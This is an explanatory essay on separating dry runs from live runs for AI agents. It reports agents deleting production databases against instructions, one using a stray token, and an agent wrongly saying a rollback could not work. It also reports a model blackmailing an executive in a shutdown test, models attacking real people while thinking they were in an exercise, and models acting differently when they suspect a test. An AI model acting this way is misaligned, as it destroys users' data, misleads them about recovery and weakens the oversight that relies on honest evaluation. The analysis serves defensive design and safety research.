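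Afterwards the agency wrote a correction template, suspended missile drills and required two officers, each with their own credentials, to validate every alert and every test. It also asked its software supplier to separate test and live alerts more clearly. The FCC's final report recommended similar measures to other agencies, and practice in a closed environment such as FEMA's test laboratory, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Requiring two people to validate tests as well as live alerts could lead to approval fatigue, though a prompt that clearly identifies an alert as live would help.

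### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. The agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. After nine days of work, it deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

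Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce one.

Lemkin had also assumed that the development version and the live app used different databases, but at the time Replit gave an app a single database for both. When some queries returned no results during a development session, the agent ran destructive commands on the shared database, damaging the live records.

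A separate credential would have stopped this. If the agent's session had contained only the address and password of a development database, the same commands would have deleted test records. The eleven warnings could only make the agent less likely to run the commands.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so people need a way to learn their recovery options without relying on the agent that made the mistake.

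Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Under Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production one. To view live data, it uses a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

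Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves.

Here the protection again depends on the preview. Suppose the agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile` in the development database. When the user publishes, Replit prompts them to confirm that this is a rename. If they don't, Replit drops the data in the old column. A careless response would therefore delete every customer's phone number, even though the agent never touched production.

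Some older apps got this separation much later. Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

Users can also remove the separation themselves. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user who found two databases "a little annoying" asked for the old arrangement back. Another suggested entering the development database's address and password in the production settings. The live app would then store its data in the database that the agent can change, as Lemkin's did.

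### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, did have a separate staging environment. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task there when it came across a credential that didn't match. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder's account, describes what happened next:

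1. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with that token.
4. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. The volume's backups went with it.

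The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had requested it, and both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without a request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services and did not know that it could delete a database. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token was the broadest type, which covered the whole account. Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's sign-up process for tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

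The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The workspace and project tokens on Railway's list limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not describe any limit on what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. A production token for managing web addresses might still have been able to delete the production volume. Preventing that requires a token limited to specific actions, like Stripe's restricted keys, which is what Crane asked for.

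Railway already had previews and an undo in its dashboard, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which had neither. Dashboard users could review a list of changes before applying them, and could recover a volume within 48 hours of deleting it. The API carried out `volumeDelete` at once because Railway had built it for scripts that expect an immediate result.

The next day was a Saturday, and the rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, so the firms had no record of newer bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct those bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

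Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. It keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The lasting loss was therefore mostly time, but a recovery that takes more than a day is of little use to a firm with customers waiting.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now also applies to deletions through the API. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. These changes protect against the same request, but they cover whole volumes, so an agent that can log in to the database could still delete the rows inside it.

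Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's tool server. The user selects which projects an agent may reach, and the server's tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. This helps only if the team revokes its older tokens, because an agent that finds an account-wide token in a file can still send requests directly to the API.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

On 28 July 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to repair the structure of a database for a personal project. The database was live, hosted on Supabase, and the developer had given the agent access to it. The agent ran the command `prisma migrate diff`, which deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt.

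Prisma is a tool for changing a database's structure, and its `migrate diff` command is a kind of preview that shows how two versions of that structure differ. To find out what a series of saved changes would produce, Prisma can run them in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied the live database.

A safeguard that screens commands by name would probably have allowed `migrate diff`, and so would a person who saw the word "diff" in an approval prompt. A list of the command's effects on the database would have shown 22 deletions, but a team that trusts `migrate diff` as a preview has no obvious reason to ask for that list.

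Separate test and live credentials help less here than in Alpaca's design, where a key from one mode doesn't work with an address from the other. A database address usually includes the user name and password, so when the agent copied one line into the wrong place, it supplied both the database's location and the credentials needed to destroy it.

Only the shadow database's login needs permission to empty a database. If the login in the live address had been read-only, the live database would have rejected the deletion and the command would have failed with an error.

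Prisma or the agent's software could also reject a shadow address that matches the live one. This check would miss some cases, because two different addresses can lead to the same database. According to Replit's documentation, for example, a database can have a direct address and a second one for shared connections, with `-pooler` added to the name.

The developer complained that older models had worked on the project without wiping the database. If they had the same access, only their choice of commands had protected the data until then.

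### Links from a test folder to real files

A similar mistake is possible with ordinary files. A link is an entry in a folder that leads to a file or folder stored somewhere else. To avoid copying a large dataset, a developer might put a link to it in a test folder. Suppose `test/data` is a link to a folder of real customer records, and an agent cleans up after its tests with one of these commands:

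```
rm -r test
rm -r test/data/*
```

The first command deletes the link but not the records. The second deletes the records, because `*` stands for everything in the folder the link points to. A filter that restricts deletions to paths under `test` would allow both.

The filter could check where each path leads before allowing or blocking a command. A more reliable protection is to run the agent under an account that can read the customer records but not change them. The operating system applies the real folder's permissions whichever path the agent uses, so the second command would fail.

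### Comparing the safeguards

The lower half of the table gives a judgement on whether each safeguard would have prevented the harm.

| | Hawaii | Replit | PocketOS | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What separated test from live | A choice in a menu | Written instructions | A staging environment | The address in a command |
| Step that crossed the line | An officer sent the live alert during a drill | The agent ran destructive commands on a shared database | The agent used an account-wide token it had found | The agent gave the live address as the disposable one |
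| Recovery | Correction after 38 minutes | Data recovered manually | All data, after more than 30 hours | Most content recovered or rebuilt |
| Preview of the effect | Only if the officer had made a slip | Yes, if a person had to approve it | Yes, if the API had required it | Yes, if it covered the shadow database |
| Separate live credential | Yes, if a second person held it | Yes | Yes, if the agent could not find one | Yes |
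| Delay or undo | No, a real warning can't wait | It limited the loss | Yes, with the delay Railway has since added | It would have limited the loss |

A separate live credential has the best record in the table, but the PocketOS incident shows how easily a team can have separate environments and still lose the benefit. The agent was working in staging, but the token in the unrelated file also gave it access to production. That token was meant for managing web addresses, but its scope was broad enough to let the agent delete everything.

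A separate credential protects the live system only if the agent can't reach another credential that works there, and only if the credentials it does have are narrow. A team can test both conditions before the agent starts work. It can list every key and token the agent's account can read, including those in old configuration files, then try a destructive action with each on a live resource created for the test. The system should refuse every attempt.

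An executor would have met both conditions for the coding agents. But a person who saw "delete volume 3d2c42fb" in the list of proposals might still have approved it, because the identifier doesn't show that the volume holds the production database.

The Hawaii case is the exception because the officers needed the live credential at all times, as emergency services and on-call engineers do. For them, separation has to come from a second person or from practice on a different machine, and Oliveira recommended both.

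### Unreported and one-sided cases

When separate credentials block an action, the system refuses the request and the agent reports an error. Teams rarely publish accounts of this, so reported incidents come mainly from teams whose separation was missing or failed. Counting those incidents therefore can't show how often separation works.

If 90% of teams let their agents reach a live credential, and separation made no difference, the chance that four randomly chosen incidents would all come from those teams is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If only half of teams did so, the chance would be about 6%. The four incidents are weak evidence that separation helps in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second. We can't tell from the published accounts which case is closer to the truth, because they don't include teams that have had no incident.

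The incidents are a weaker argument for separation than the mechanism itself: if the database rejects a deletion, the data remains, whatever the agent intended. The incidents are most useful for showing how teams lose that protection, through a shared database, a forgotten token or a misplaced address.

The accounts also vary in reliability. Two official inquiries examined the Hawaii alert, although the FCC never interviewed the officer who sent it. Most of the detail on Replit comes from the customer, but Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The Claude Opus 5 case rests on a Reddit post by the developer, who had an interest in blaming the model.

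In the Replit and PocketOS cases, part of the account comes from the agents. When Crane asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action. The deletion request is better evidence, and Crane and Railway published the same one.

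Crane and Railway both wrote long accounts of the PocketOS incident, and each leaves out something important. Crane posted before the recovery, so a reader would conclude that three months of bookings were permanently lost. Railway's account describes the recovery but not the Saturday that the rental firms spent without their records.

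## Whether agents behave the same in a dry run

Whether or not it is true, the PocketOS agent's explanation that it had expected to affect only staging raises a problem for any dry run of an agent. A language model's choices depend partly on how it interprets its situation, so it may act differently when it interprets a run as having no real effects.

### Previewing an action and judging an agent

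Suppose the shop's agent proposes 40 refunds in a dry run, a reviewer approves the list, and an executor issues exactly those refunds. The reviewer judged the same list that takes effect, so it doesn't matter whether the agent thought the refunds were pretend. It would matter only if the agent started again in the live run and wrote a new list.

A team can also use dry runs to decide whether an agent deserves live access. The shop might give its agent 300 refund tasks with a simulated payment service and, if nothing goes wrong, hand it a live key. The shop would then be relying on the agent to act the same way with real money. A simple formula shows how this can fail:

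```
harm rate = b × t + (1 − b) × r
```

Here *b* is the share of runs the agent believes are tests, *t* is its rate of harmful conduct in those runs, and *r* is its rate in runs it believes are real. Dry runs and live runs will usually have different values of *b*, so their harm rates will differ unless *t* and *r* are equal.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment, published in June 2025, was an early comparison of how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested and when it thinks the situation is real. Claude Opus 4 handled email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test.

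With those figures, an agent that took 90% of its dry runs for tests would misbehave in about 11% of all its dry runs. If it took only 1% of its live runs for tests, it would misbehave in about 55% of all its live runs. However, the model itself judged which runs were tests, so the experiment doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference. The scenario was also extreme, and the model is now old.

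A clean record is also less informative when the agent recognises tests. If it took 270 of 300 clean runs for tests, only 30 show how it behaves when it believes its actions count. The upper limit on its rate of harmful conduct in such runs is then about 10% rather than 1%.

### How realistic a test can be

One way to keep a model from recognising a test is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had unreleased OpenAI models write the next reply. In these simulations, the models suspected a test about as often as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional safety tests.

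The method also forecast whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. It predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

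An agent can therefore behave differently in a dry run even if it hasn't detected that it is in one. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes: messier requests, confusingly similar tools, failed connections, and costs that the test leaves out. It cites results in which GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool-calling tasks in English and 28.5% in Chinese, often because it filled in a tool's inputs in the user's language. In the refund example, a simulated payment service that never times out would not show whether the agent sends a refund twice when it gets no reply.

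Companies already use simulated runs as evidence when releasing a model. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it listed models' recognition of tests as a limitation of the results. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection.

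### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

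The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack:

1. They returned to the point at which the model was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They edited the summary of its earlier work, which a model relies on when a task is too long for its memory. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.
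3. They let the model continue, with another model simulating the replies from its tools. Nothing it did could reach the internet.
4. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

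When the researchers added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit prohibition worked far better than facts about the target, but that failure rate is still high for such a clear instruction. The model might have obeyed more reliably if the prohibition had been in a direct message from a user.

#### The change in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

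| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
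| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they would keep to their limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. The researchers point out that the attacks still went beyond its instructions. They recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

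GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly stopped at practical obstacles, which a live credential removes. A team that judges an agent by its dry runs should therefore check why the agent held back, as well as how often.

### Why realistic benchmarks report more unsafe behaviour

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 sets of safety tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Rates of unsafe behaviour were consistently higher in tests with more realistic environments than in less realistic tests of similar risks. This is what one would expect if agents behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

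But the benchmarks differ in other ways. AgentHarm, one of the less realistic ones, gives agents openly harmful tasks and a fixed set of made-up tools, and scores them against human-written rubrics. The more realistic ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet targets, gives them a command line, and uses a language model to judge the results. An agent with a command line has more ways to cause damage, and most models have had less training against quiet rule-breaking than against openly harmful requests. Either difference could raise the unsafe rate without any change in what the agent believes.

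Only five of the 40 benchmarks use live systems or real tools in an isolated environment, so a few unusual designs could produce much of the pattern. Low realism can also inflate the unsafe rate. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, 31.2% of the reported failures were false alarms.

Which model looks safest also depends on the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, and agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A shop that used one of these rankings to choose its refund agent might have chosen a different model if it had used another.

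A fair test of whether realism changes an agent's behavior would keep the task, tools and scoring the same and change only the signs that the situation is real. The UK institute's replays came close to this, and the signs made no difference to Mythos 5's attack rate. That result covers one model partway through one attack, so realism could still matter for other models or in other situations.

### When an agent takes a live system for a simulation

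An agent that is used to simulations may mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used those details to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept writing that the internet was simulated.

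The run contained plenty of evidence against that belief. When Anthropic showed each tool result from the run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with edits. Adding signs of a real system at one point in the run raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside its limits about 45% of the time. When Anthropic instead added a line to the latest tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

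The UK institute's statements had no such effect, possibly in part because they were in a summary of past work, while Anthropic's line was in the newest message. In a related test, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Knowing that a system is real doesn't always stop an agent from attacking it either. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

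In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on a live system.

Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. But agents sometimes think they are in a simulation during ordinary work, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal use. Even without a hacking exercise, an agent can treat a live system as disposable and wipe it, as Claude Opus 5 did with a developer's database.

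### Whether to tell the agent which mode it is in

#### Hiding the mode

If an agent can't tell a dry run from a live run, its behavior in the dry run is better evidence of how it will behave in the live one. To hide the difference, a team has to give the simulated tools the same names, replies and delays as the live ones, but simulated tools are often inaccurate.

The team also can't easily check whether the agent believed the dry run was real. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Even so, a team that only searches the agent's reasoning for the word "test" will probably miss many of its suspicions.

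Hiding the mode is also risky if any tool is still live. An agent that believes it has refunded a customer may then email them, and the email will be real unless the team has simulated the email tool too. Repeated exposure to convincing fakes might also give an agent reason to doubt real systems, although none of these experiments measured that.

#### Telling the agent plainly

There is little reason to hide a dry run from the agent when it only previews one action. An agent that knows it is in a dry run can also use a placeholder for a refund ID instead of inventing one.

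The label has to be right, however. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompt included the false statement that the model was cut off from the internet, which gave the model a ready explanation for everything it found there. Software should therefore set the label based on what the credential can do, as with TradeZero's check of the account type.

Anthropic's reminder test suggests repeating the label in every tool result, not only at the start of the task. The label should also state what the agent may touch, since facts about reality did not stop Mythos 5 in the UK institute's replays and did not stop Opus 4.7 at all. In the refund example, each reply could carry a line like this:

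```
LIVE ACCOUNT. Real money. Allowed: refunds on the approved list only.
```

This line is still only text, and 3 of 25 runs ignored a plainer one. The credential has to enforce the same limit.

#### Starting live with a narrow scope

The remaining option is to let the agent do a small amount of real work. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank combines this with simulation to test its customer service agents. Simulated customers talk to each new version, and a simulator answers its tool calls. Versions that pass go on to a live trial with some of the bank's real customers.

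Nubank screened models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose raised the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points in the live trial. Simulated and live scores also rose and fell together across four earlier versions of an agent. But these results measure everyday quality, and a simulation that ranks agents well on that may still miss a rare harmful action.

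The shop could do the same with its refund agent. After a set of dry runs, it could give the agent a live key behind an executor that allows at most five refunds a day, each up to $50. The shop could then lose no more than $250 a day, and an employee could check every refund the next morning. After 60 days without a wrong refund, the shop would have up to 300 real cases and wouldn't need to guess whether the agent had treated them as real.

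The shop should reject an agent that does badly in the dry runs, and let one that does well issue only the five refunds. I would choose this over hiding the mode from any agent whose mistakes the shop can afford at that size. It doesn't suit actions that could be disastrous the first time, such as deleting a production database. Those should still go through a reviewer and an executor, however well the agent has done.

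Small limits also don't show how an agent behaves when larger temptations and larger mistakes are possible. An agent that has handled 300 refunds of $50 has never been able to issue one of $5,000, so the shop should raise the limit in steps and restart the count of clean cases after each increase.
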